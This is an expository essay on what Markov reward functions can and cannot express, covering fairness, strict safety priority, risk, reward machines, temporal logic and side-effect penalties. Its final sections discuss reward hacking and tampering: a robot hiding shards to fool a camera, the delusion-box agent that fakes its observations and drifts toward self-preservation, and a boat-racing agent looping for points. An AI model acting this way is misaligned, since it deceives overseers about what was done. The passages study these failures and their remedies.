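| A coin toss decides each time | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

One natural rule is to do as well as possible by whoever is worse off. Another is to maximize the number of people who reach a minimum standard. Both rules rank tossing the coin above the other two policies, and rank those two equally. But under any single reward, the coin-tossing robot's expected return is the average of the expected returns of the two policies it mixes, so it can't be higher than both.

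By a general theorem, if a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. Here, equal weights give all three policies a return of 10, and unequal weights favour one child, so no single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking. The exceptions are cases where the rule isn't needed. If Ben were worse off under every policy, for example, his reward alone would be enough.

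This is close to a theorem in welfare economics that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences and the group's preferences have a utility function, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because an agent in a particular environment can bring about only some of the gambles that Harsanyi's argument uses, and may face infinitely many histories.

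The similarity matters because people read Harsanyi's theorem as a case for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. If you accept the assumptions, the worst-off-first rule was already a mistake, and it is no loss that a reward can't express it. Those who think fairness matters in itself will see the same mathematics as a reason against using reward, and the theorem doesn't show which view is right.

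Worst-off-first, in this form, also doesn't capture everything parents mean by fairness, because it depends only on expected returns. A robot that tosses one coin on the first evening and lets the winner pick every story for the rest of their childhood also gives each child an expected return of 5.

### Safety first

Under a rule of strict priority, the designer ranks policies by safety and uses everything else only to break ties. A weighted sum of safety and usefulness cannot reproduce this ranking if the robot can randomise between policies. If the sum multiplies safety by a thousand, for example, a policy that is safer by 0.001 but less useful by 2 ranks lower. A larger multiplier only moves the problem to smaller differences in safety. If the robot had a finite list of policies, there would be a smallest difference, and some multiplier would be large enough. Randomising can make the difference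 arbitrarily small, so no multiplier is large enough.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, reduce this to a single axiom, Safety First. One outcome is infinitely bad, so any gamble with some chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. These preferences violate continuity, so no single number can represent them. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when the other route is safer, but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally risky. The agent needs to track two quantities, comparing routes first by the chance of staying safe and then, if those chances are equal, by expected reward.

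Anyone who drives a child to the cinema violates Safety First. Most people seem to want a limit on risk, below which other things can count.

Bowling and colleagues show how such limits affect the axioms with a small example. An agent chooses between L and R twice. There are two rewards, one of which could represent work done and the other safety.

| History | Work | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| L, then L | 1 | −1 |
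| L, then R | 0 | −1 |
| R, then L | 1 | −1 |
| R, then R | 0 | 1 |

The aim is to get as much work done as possible while keeping average safety at zero or above. An even chance of RL and RR averages 0.5 for work and 0 for safety, which is just acceptable. Choosing LL for certain gets more work done, but its safety is −1, so the gamble is better.

Suppose each of these options is replaced by a coin flip between it and RR. The mixture with the gamble scores 0.25 for work and 0.5 for safety, while the mixture with LL scores 0.5 for work and 0 for safety. Both mixtures are acceptable, and the one with LL is now preferred because it gets more work done. Mixing the same thing into both options has reversed their order, which violates independence. The animal that chose between two meadows made the same reversal.

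Continuity fails as well. The gamble between RL and RR is better than an even chance of LR and RR, which is also acceptable but gets no work done. Both gambles are better than LL. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of the first gamble and LL to be exactly as good as the second gamble. But no mixture is, because even the slightest chance of LL takes average safety below zero and makes the mixture worse than the second gamble.

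It isn't obvious that we should keep the limit here. LL is too dangerous to choose outright, but it becomes acceptable when a coin flip decides between it and RR, because RR is safe enough to bring the average risk under the limit. Someone running a factory might accept risk averaged this way, but someone who says "don't endanger my children" probably isn't thinking of an average. A designer who finds that a constraint can't be turned into a reward should therefore check whether the constraint matches what people want.

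### Prudence

Suppose one policy reliably earns 5, and another has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists usually explain this caution by saying that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the benefit is the square root of the amount, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

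Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot write a new reward whose return is the square root of the old one. If two reward functions rank every conceivable history in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5 (in practice it is nearly always 0.9 or more), then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Such changes never affect a choice between gambles. This result rules out all the standard formulas for risk aversion, including the logarithm.

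The problem comes from adding up gains over time. Gaining 5 raises the square root of an agent's total by 2.24 if it has nothing so far, but by only 0.87 if it already has 6. The reward for the same step would therefore have to depend on what came before.

A reward over states can express prudence about a single known gamble, but not prudence as a general habit. If the gamble happens only once, the designer can attach rewards of 2.24, 3.32 and 0 to the three final states. More generally, where each state can be reached by only one route, a designer can transform the returns in any way. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but point out that it takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would no longer encourage the same behaviour in a different one.

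In an example from Bowling and colleagues, caution means avoiding variation in the total reward. Chance first gives the agent 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what chance gave makes the total exactly 1. If the objective is the mean minus more than twice the variance, the second plan is better, and it requires remembering the first result. But it also requires the agent to refuse a free reward whenever chance gave it 1. Few prudent people would do that, so penalising variance is a poor model of prudence. The square root also depends on the past but doesn't have this defect.

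### Keeping options open

People often value an option they never use, such as being able to leave a job. The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to keep such an option open, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

Two houses can have the same rooms, but in one the cellar door opens from both sides, and in the other it locks behind whoever goes in. Entering the cellar is harmless in the first house but breaks an instruction not to get trapped in the second. A reward over states gives the same number for being in the cellar in both houses, so it can't be right in both.

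Skalse and Abate prove that for any single environment, such as one house, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal task does. They also prove that no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. To write the reward for one house, the designer has to work out every state from which the robot can't get back. But reinforcement learning is largely meant to let the agent learn its way around a place nobody has mapped for it.

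Modal instructions are still worth giving, partly because they remain useful when the designer is wrong about the environment. An engineer who trains a robot in simulation could tell it never to enter an unsafe state, or never to enter a state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. If the simulation makes accidents look rarer than they are, the second instruction leaves some margin for error.

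A reward over states can fail in the same way for tasks that have nothing to do with possibility. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the same two actions have opposite effects. Suppose a robot should press a green button whenever it is in the kitchen and a red one whenever it is in the hall. In one house, green keeps the robot where it is and red sends it to the other room, so a reward of 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall produces the right behaviour. In the other house, the buttons' effects are swapped, so the rewards must be swapped too, and no single reward over the two rooms works in both houses.

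In this case, a reward for pressing the right button in each room would solve the problem, because the instruction was about actions. The researchers suspect that rewards on actions can fail in similar ways, but they didn't prove it. They did show that the linear program can check a set of environments at once by combining their requirements. That helps a designer who knows which houses the robot might end up in.

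### People who differ in patience

Combining people's wishes gets harder when some of them care more about the distant future than others. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts with one person who has two aims. Each day they either play, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or work, which is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two returns gives these totals:

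| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The person's best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, by the same calculation, the best plan is to play for one more day. The person keeps putting off work this way and ends up following the worst plan, even though they chose the best one available each morning.

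The same thing can happen to a household robot that serves a patient person and an impatient one. Pitis requires that the combined preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, rank two options equally whenever both people do, and be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about what to do tomorrow still hold tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the two people's values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Looking one step ahead multiplies each person's future value by that person's own discount, giving w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Dynamic consistency requires this to equal one common discount times the original sum, γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂), apart from a constant. If both weights are nonzero and the two future values can vary independently, this is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

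A reward can therefore serve both people consistently only if they are equally patient, or if it takes account of the past. (Pitis shows that one extra number per person is enough of the past to keep.)

There are two ways to resist the conclusion. First, there may be a correct degree of patience that everyone ought to have, which the robot should then apply to everyone. Pitis leaves this open. Second, we could give up dynamic consistency. If plans must never change and the people are successive generations, whoever is alive at the start decides for everyone who comes later. Pitis considers this a strong case against letting the axiom settle long-run policy.

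### What the results take for granted

The main reply to these arguments is that the researchers fix the description of the state in advance and then expect the reward to represent a great deal.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, in their set-up, Alice has to work with the states and actions she is given. If Sunday's state also recorded who picked on Saturday, a reward of 1 for letting the other child pick would be enough to make the robot take turns. The same goes for a robot on a grid if its state includes the direction of its last move. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues therefore suggest using their test as a diagnostic. If it finds no reward for a task, the state description may be leaving something out.

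But the state in the bedtime story example was already complete in the usual sense, because knowing the day is enough to predict everything that will happen next. Who picked yesterday doesn't change that prediction, but the parents still care about it. A designer who includes in the state only what the robot needs for prediction will leave out anything that matters to people but doesn't affect what happens next.

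The other part of the reply is that training only has to find the best policy, so the reward doesn't need to rank every bad policy correctly. A Markov reward can always make a given deterministic policy optimal. This makes the objection from modal tasks much weaker, at least in a single known house, and does the same for the objection from strict priority when the safest policy is deterministic.

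For fairness and limits on risk, the reply fails even on its own terms, because the best policy may have to randomise. Any Markov reward that makes the coin-tossing robot optimal also makes it optimal to let Ann pick every time. In the example with work and safety, the only plan that stays within the limit without randomising is RR, which gets no work done. Choosing R and then tossing a coin also stays within the limit and averages 0.5. But any Markov reward that makes this plan optimal also makes RL optimal, and RL breaks the limit every time.

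Engineers keep using Markov rewards mostly for reasons other than their expressiveness. Abel and Ho point out that these rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and that many planning and learning algorithms depend on this. Among the alternatives they list, goals with constraints, strict priorities or an attitude to risk can all express more than a Markov reward.

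## Do memory, several rewards or constraints remove the limits?

A shop owner wants a robot to deliver a parcel only if the shop promised it for that day. In the morning, the shop either makes the promise or doesn't. In the afternoon, the robot stands at the depot with the parcel and can deliver it or wait. The robot delivers to a locker, so what happens after a delivery is the same with or without a promise. Keeping a promise is worth 15 to the owner and a trip costs 5, so a promised delivery is worth 10, an unpromised delivery is worth −5, and waiting is worth 0.

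No reward on the current step fits these preferences. The afternoon state is the same in both cases, so the reward function has only one number for delivering, D, and one for waiting, W. The robot should deliver if it made a promise, which requires D > W, and wait if it didn't, which requires D < W. Changing the discount or the morning's reward doesn't help, because neither can reverse the order of D and W.

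### One bit of memory

Now add one bit to the state, m, which is 1 while a promise is outstanding and 0 otherwise. The shop's promise sets it to 1 and a delivery sets it back to 0. The reward

r(deliver) = 15m − 5, r(wait) = 0

gives 10 for a promised delivery and −5 for an unpromised one, as the owner wants. It depends only on the current step, because the current state now includes the one fact about the past that matters.

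The robot has to see the bit m as well. If the shop makes a promise on half of all mornings, a robot that sees m delivers on those days and earns 5 a day on average. A robot that gets the same rewards but can't see m has to treat all afternoons alike, so it does best by delivering every day, which earns an average of 2.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) makes this point about a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it and hasn't had it yet. Its algorithms compare histories that led to a reward with histories that didn't to learn what the robot needs to remember.

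Adding the bit makes a suitable reward possible, but someone still has to choose the numbers. If the robot can make promises itself, it gains under the reward above by promising parcels to people who don't need them, since it earns 10 each time it makes a promise and then delivers. If the owner instead penalises broken promises and gives nothing for kept ones, the robot does best to promise nothing. The penalty is closer to what most people think, which is that they have a duty to keep their promises but no duty to make more of them. However, a shop that never promises anything will lose its customers.

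### What it costs to remember

Tracking a separate promise for each of twenty customers takes twenty bits, which multiplies the number of states by about a million. Abel and colleagues asked whether rewards that depend on history also require a new state space, but left the question for later work. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) took it up in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*.

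An algorithm can construct the larger state space. In the method that *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove) describes, the designer attaches rewards to formulas in a logic about the past, which has operators for "previously", "once", "always so far" and "since". The formula for a kept promise is true when a delivery happens now and, as of the previous step, none had happened since the latest promise. The designer can also grade the reward by speed. If the robot receives 5 for a delivery within three days of the promise, 3 more if it comes within two days and another 2 if it comes the next day, the total is 5, 8 or 10.

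The algorithm works backwards from each formula, calculating what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now, and then what must have been true a step before that. It labels the states with these conditions. The result is an ordinary MDP in which every policy has the same return as the corresponding policy in the original problem, so any standard method can solve it.

If the formulas have a total length of L, the new MDP can have up to 2^L times as many states as the old one. It is often much smaller. For example, a reward for having reached a goal at some time in the past needs only one bit of memory. But if the robot earns a reward whenever a certain light was on exactly twenty steps ago, it has to remember whether the light was on at each of the last twenty steps. Any construction must therefore distinguish 2^20 possibilities.

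### Reward machines

A reward machine tracks progress through the stages of a task. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between machine states when certain events happen, and a reward function for each machine state. The parcel robot needs two machine states, "nothing owed" and "delivery owed". In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine changes state when the robot picks up the coffee, and it ends the task without a reward if the robot breaks a decoration.

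If the robot's decisions depend on both the environment's state and the machine's state, the task is again an ordinary MDP. With 1,000 environment states and 5 machine states, the MDP has 5,000 states.

A reward machine can handle sequences, loops, conditions and safety rules, but it can't count without limit. It could track how many more promises the robot has made than kept, up to ten, with a machine state for each number, but no finite machine can do this without an upper limit. A computer program can, and Abel and Ho list programs that produce rewards among the richer ways to express goals. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), ordinary reward machines also can't represent noisy rewards, such as a payment for ore that varies from one sale to the next. This is a problem for learning a machine from data, but it matters less for expressing values,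 because replacing independent noise with its average leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged.

The larger state space slows learning, but the robot can regain much of the lost speed if it has access to the reward machine. Suppose it makes a delivery when nothing is owed and loses 5. It can use the reward machine to work out that the same trip would have earned 10 if a delivery had been owed, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a standard learning algorithm still finds an optimal policy this way, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Their faster method, which learns each stage of the task separately, can settle on a worse policy. In the coffee task, it goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

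*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns how the environment works separately from how the task works. When given the reward machine, it needed about a hundredth as much experience as the best earlier methods, and in one case about a thousandth.

These methods all need a way to detect the relevant events. The parcel robot's machine has just two states, but it works only if the robot can tell that someone has made a promise.

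### Promises without a deadline

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language that engineers first used to check computer systems. It has operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", so one short formula can express "whenever the shop makes a promise, the robot eventually delivers". The robot then maximises the probability that the formula comes true.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no algorithm can reliably learn many objectives written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Learning is reliable in their sense if, after a number of steps known in advance, the algorithm has very probably found a nearly optimal policy. Such an algorithm exists only for formulas that are guaranteed to prove true or false within some fixed number of steps.

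The proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a robot has to get a parcel through a hatch eventually. Each press of one button opens the hatch with probability p, and each press of another jams it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. After N presses, the chance that the robot has seen either button work is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1 per cent after a thousand presses, so the robot will almost certainly have to guess which button to use. If it then keeps pressing that button, it is certain to succeed in the long run if it guessed right and certain to fail if it guessed wrong. More practice doesn't solve the problem, because for any N, p can be so small that the robot will almost certainly still have to guess.

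Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty by giving little weight to the distant future. With a reward of 1 for opening the hatch and a discount of 0.99 per press, even pressing the right button has an expected return of about 0.0001, so a wrong guess reduces the return by almost nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the owner cares about promises that take a very long time to keep.

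Translating LTL into rewards has also proved difficult. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a translation published in 2014, to which other researchers found counterexamples in 2019. Later versions become exact only as certain settings approach a limit they can never reach. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that, for robots that maximise their long-run average reward per step, rewards without memory can't replace LTL goals in general, but rewards from a reward machine can. A robot can learn the right policy from such rewards in the limit, but by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, nobody can say in advance how long that will take. The owner can get a guarantee on learning time by giving the goal a deadline, such as delivery within thirty steps of a single promise.

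### More than one number

Adding memory of the past to the state helps a reward represent preferences that violate only temporal γ-indifference. If the preferences also violate independence, continuity or completeness, adding more memory doesn't help, and the usual response is to use several rewards.

| Route | Accidents per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 0 | 60 |
| Main street | 1 | 40 |
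| Past the school | 10 | 35 |

A designer can combine safety and speed in at least three ways.

- **A penalty** is an ordinary single reward. If each accident per million trips counts as much as 3 minutes, the routes score 60, 43 and 65, and the robot takes the main street.
- **Strict priority** for safety, with time only as a tie-breaker, sends the robot along the ring road.
- **A constraint** sets a limit, such as an average of at most 5 accidents per million trips, and minimises time within it. The best policy takes the main street on five trips out of nine and drives past the school on the other four. Its risk is exactly 5, and its average time is just under 38 minutes.

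Ranking rewards in strict priority violates only continuity, one of the four classical axioms about preferences. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers. You compare two lists number by number, and the first difference decides which is better. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of steps, where the reward is also a list. They prove that, with suitable discounting, there is a policy that is optimal from every starting state and always picks the same action in a given state, just as there is with ordinary rewards.

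Adding constraints also violates independence and removes these guarantees. The best policy may have to randomise, as it does here, and may depend on where the robot starts.

Under strict priority, time would almost never count in practice, because a robot has to estimate risks and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. The robot could treat routes as tied when their risks are close, but this violates transitivity. The ring road may tie with a second route, and the second with a third, even though the third is clearly more dangerous than the ring road. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals people can't trade off at all may be uncommon in practice.

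Designers can also use several rewards just to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) does this for the turn-taking task that a single reward could not capture. In the bedtime story version, whenever Ben picks the book, one reward is 1 and the other is −1. A policy is acceptable if its return is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second, so the discounted total of Ben's picks must lie between 2 and 8. That total is 4.74 or 5.26 when the children take turns, 0 when Ann always picks and 10 when Ben always picks, so only the two turn-taking policies are acceptable.

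Miura proves that such thresholds can separate any two sets of policies that always pick definite actions, as long as no acceptable policy leads to the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. The proof may need one reward for each unacceptable policy, and there could be billions of these. The thresholds may also allow more than the parents expect. Tossing a coin every evening gives Ben a total of 5, and letting Ann pick the first ten stories and Ben all the rest gives him 3.5, so both policies pass. Miura notes that tasks like this can violate independence. Here, "always Ann" and "always Ben" are both unacceptable, but an even gamble between them passes.

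All of these methods keep completeness, the requirement that any two options can be ranked. A robot could drop this requirement by preferring one option to another only when the first is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. If that rule left the two options facing Sartre's student unranked, the robot would have to leave the choice to him.

Robots can be trained on most of these goals. Skalse and Abate cite learning algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and caution about risk, and suggest how to build an algorithm for any smooth rule that combines several returns. The designer still has to choose the order of priority, the constraints or the rule.

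### Penalties for closing off options

Instructions such as "don't get trapped" depend on what the agent can still do, and neither memory nor extra rewards on states can convey them in every environment. One attempt to convey them is to penalize side effects. A robot with a narrow task may break or block things its designer forgot to mention, and the penalty is meant to discourage this without the designer having to list everything that matters.

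Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability, which measures how many states the robot has put out of reach. In a simple form it is

penalty(s) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

Here s is the current state, and b is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The sum runs over all N states x.

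Suppose the two houses with different cellar doors each have nine rooms and a cellar. A robot that does nothing stays in the hall and can reach all ten places. In the house where the cellar door locks behind it, a robot in the cellar can reach only the cellar, so the penalty is 9/10. In the other house, the penalty is 0. Because R depends on how each house works, the same formula is right in both, which no ordinary reward could be. The robot therefore has to learn what it could do as well as what happens.

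Krakovna and colleagues tested the relative reachability penalty in small grid worlds. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and taking the shortest path pushes the box into a corner that the agent can't get it out of. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly takes that path. With the penalty, it takes a longer path that leaves the box movable.

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, such as people eating their food. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, it may undo its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken without the robot.

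The formula also gives every state the same weight, whether or not anyone cares about it. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to do a list of other tasks. It penalises gains as well as losses so that the robot doesn't gather power it has no use for. Neither method removes the need to know which options people value, because people sometimes close off an option on purpose, as parents do when they lock the medicine cabinet.

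### When every behaviour is optimal

If the state includes the whole past, finding a reward that fits a given behaviour can seem too easy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem for coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose choices are consistent must act as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, if every history in which a robot has always twitched has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, then constant twitching is the only optimal policy. A utility function can be built in the same way for any deterministic behaviour. So knowing only that a robot maximises some utility over histories doesn't help us predict what it will do.

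A similar problem arises in ethics. Consequentialists believe that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Many people believe in duties that don't seem to fit this view. For instance, they think you shouldn't break a promise even if breaking it would stop two other people from breaking theirs, and so result in fewer broken promises. Philosophers can "consequentialise" this duty by rewriting it as a ranking of outcomes. They include who broke each promise in the description of the outcome, then rank "I broke my promise" below "two other people broke theirs".

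A reward function can easily copy a robot's duty to keep its own promises by giving −10 when that robot breaks a promise and 0 when another robot does. But each robot then ranks outcomes differently, so the numbers no longer measure how good the world is. They also don't explain the duty. The outcome ranks low because breaking a promise is wrong, and the designer had to know that before choosing the number.

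If every value can be rewritten in this way, the claim that a reward over histories can represent human values would be true whatever people valued, so we would learn nothing about their values from it.

This objection is right about the least demanding standard, which requires only that the desired policy be optimal. It is weaker when the reward must rank all gambles correctly. Someone who limits the average risk of an accident violates independence, so no utility over histories fits their preferences, however much of the past it includes. A defender could add the risks the robot ran to the description of each history, much as the parent with one theatre ticket added the coin toss. But without a limit on such additions, the claim becomes trivial again. A reasonable limit is to distinguish two histories only where people think the difference matters, as most parents would with a fair toss.

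Some philosophers think that if you have made two promises and can keep only one, you do wrong whatever you choose. A reward still can't represent this view when a robot has a finite number of options, because at least one of them is always optimal. Miura's thresholds could represent it, because it is possible that no policy passes them all.

Finding a short reward that fits someone's choices is informative, even though finding one of unlimited length isn't. Suppose a robot can be in 1,000 situations and has two actions in each, so it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of at most 100 bits. If each description picks out one reward, and a fixed rule breaks ties between actions, fewer than one in 2⁸⁹⁹ of the policies can be optimal for a reward that short. So if someone's considered choices did fit a short reward, that would be a remarkable fact about them, and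 we could use it to predict choices they hadn't made yet.

A short reward doesn't show that an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense, since "1 for each twitch" is also short. The parcel robot is different because its reward also lets us predict how its behaviour will change with its surroundings. If someone blocks the usual road, the robot will look for another way to deliver the parcels it owes, and if the shop stops making promises, the robot will stop delivering. One bit and three numbers are enough for this in a town of any size, as long as the robot owes only one parcel at a time. The theorems that guarantee a reward over histories put no limit on its length, so they leave open whether fairness or friendship could be written down nearly as briefly.

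## What if the reward can be computed only from observations?

Suppose a household robot has smashed a cup, and its reward depends only on the latest image from a camera that points at the floor. The robot can push the pieces behind the sofa in one step or take them to the bin in three. The camera shows a mess until the pieces are out of view and a clean floor afterward, so the designer can set only two rewards, one for each image. If the clean floor has the higher reward, the robot's best option is to push the pieces behind the sofa, because the floor looks clean two steps sooner. If the mess has the higher reward, its best option is to leave the pieces where they are. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal. No reward based on these images makes using the bin the only best option, but a reward over states could do so by assigning a low value to states where the pieces are behind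 the sofa.

Alexander Turner argues in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* (2019) that this problem is general. Turner imagines a moral and intelligent person who studies each camera image at length before scoring it. Even this judge can't score the images properly, because many different states of the world can produce the same image. An image of people dying may show a real disaster or a skilful fake, and a black image could mean almost anything.

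A comment below Turner's essay gives the example of a robot that should gather all the blue blocks in a room. A reward for blue in the camera image may work well if the robot can only pick up blocks and move them. It works badly if the robot also has a brush and some blue paint. The reward function is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell whether it is good by looking at it alone. The designer has to work out every way the robot could produce the rewarded images.

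Rewards over states had a similar weakness when the same buttons did opposite things in two houses. But in a single house that the robot can observe fully, every deterministic policy has some Markov reward that ranks it above all policies that behave differently. A reward on observations can't always do this, as the broken cup example shows.

Turner's argument applies to agents that plan far ahead, see only part of the world and receive a reward for what they observe at that moment. Richer observations reduce the problem, and a second camera above the bin would solve it in this example. Grading the last few images together helps less, because the robot could wait two steps and then push the pieces behind the sofa, and the camera would record the same images as if the robot had taken them to the bin. Turner also exempts methods in which people grade whole sequences of observations, but those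 sequences have to show where the pieces went.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that a reward function defined on the whole history of observations and actions can still reward the robot only for following a chosen policy. As before, the designer then has to know the right policy already.

### The delusion box

The robot can earn the reward without touching the pieces if it can hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study an extreme version, in which every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the program that the box runs, so it can give itself any observation. They consider four ideal agents with different aims.

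- A reinforcement learning agent, whose reward is part of its observation, sets the reward to its maximum and leaves the rest of the observation alone.
- An agent whose goal is a pattern of observations fakes the pattern if that is quicker than achieving it.
- An agent that earns utility by predicting its next observation makes its observations trivially predictable.
- An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

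The reinforcement learning agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists to use it. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it would get from honest work in a world with a box. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least P per step, since a real box gives the maximum reward of 1. Honest work has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P), since it can earn at most 1 per step in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, this threshold is about 83 per cent.

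Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. An agent that already gives itself the maximum reward can lose it only if the code that does this is changed. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

### When the reward signal is wrong

An agent can also receive a false reward without trying to. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program found a small lagoon where it could hit the same targets again and again, and scored highly while losing every race. A house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

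The paper models such cases as a corrupt-reward MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function that turns each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. The agent should maximize the true reward, but it receives only the observed reward.

Without some limit on how the observed reward can be corrupted, no policy is guaranteed to do well. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes. In one possible world, the shower is really worth 0 and the cakes 1, and in another it is the other way round. The robot behaves the same way in both worlds because it observes the same things. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower and the rest baking, it loses f per step in the first world and 1 − f in the second, compared with the best policy. One of these losses is at least a half. The general proof pairs every world with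 a mirror image, in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x but the observed rewards stay the same. Any policy's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

An agent can do badly even if corruption is rare, as it presumably is in practice. The researchers consider an agent that knows at most two states are corrupt and treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After trying every state, this agent settles on the one that seems best, which in some environments is corrupt. It gets no evidence of the corruption because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Its average loss can come close to the worst possible.

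The first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If the robot mishears in at most one room, it can ask in three rooms and go with the majority. The paper proves that an agent with enough such sources learns the true reward. Stories and careful human evaluations work well here because they can describe any state from anywhere. Watching what a person does is less reliable, since it mostly reveals how good the nearby states are. The proof assumes that errors depend on where the robot is when it gets the information, as they would with a faulty sensor. If people are wrong about showers in every room, a majority vote doesn't help.

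The second remedy, quantilisation, is to choose at random among the options with high observed reward instead of taking the one with the highest. Suppose 500 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and one of them is corrupt and has a true reward of 0. An agent that picks one of the 500 at random and stays there gets at least 0.9 × 499/500, or about 0.898, per step on average. An agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward gets nothing if that state is the corrupt one. Quantilisation works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. When an agent can't stay in one good state, the method requires estimating the value of every policy, and the researchers consider that version unsuitable for practical use.

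### A reward on the agent's model of the world

People often care about things they aren't observing. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of dogs that are out of sight. Hibbard is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, based on a mental model of the house rather than any present observation. A film of happy dogs wouldn't be an acceptable substitute, because Hibbard would know it was a film.

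Hibbard proposes building agents that work the same way. The agent first learns a model of its environment, q, which is the most probable explanation of its history h of observations and actions. It then calculates its utility from the hidden states in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

The sum runs over every sequence of hidden states, z, that the model allows. It weights each sequence's utility by that sequence's probability given the agent's history.

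In one of Hibbard's examples, the world consists of three on-off variables that follow a repeating pattern. At each step, there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a delusion box that can overwrite both observations. An agent that keeps watching can guess right every time, because the third variable copies the previous value of one it can see. If it fakes its observations for a hundred steps, it loses track of the errors, and its guess is right only about two times in three. The agent predicts this loss using its model, so it does not use the box.

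Everitt and colleagues generalise the idea with causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. When the reward depends on observations, there are two chains. The designer wants the agent to use the one that leads from the action through the state of the world and the observation to the reward. The other leads from the action to whatever connects the state with the observation, such as the camera lens, and then through the observation to the reward.

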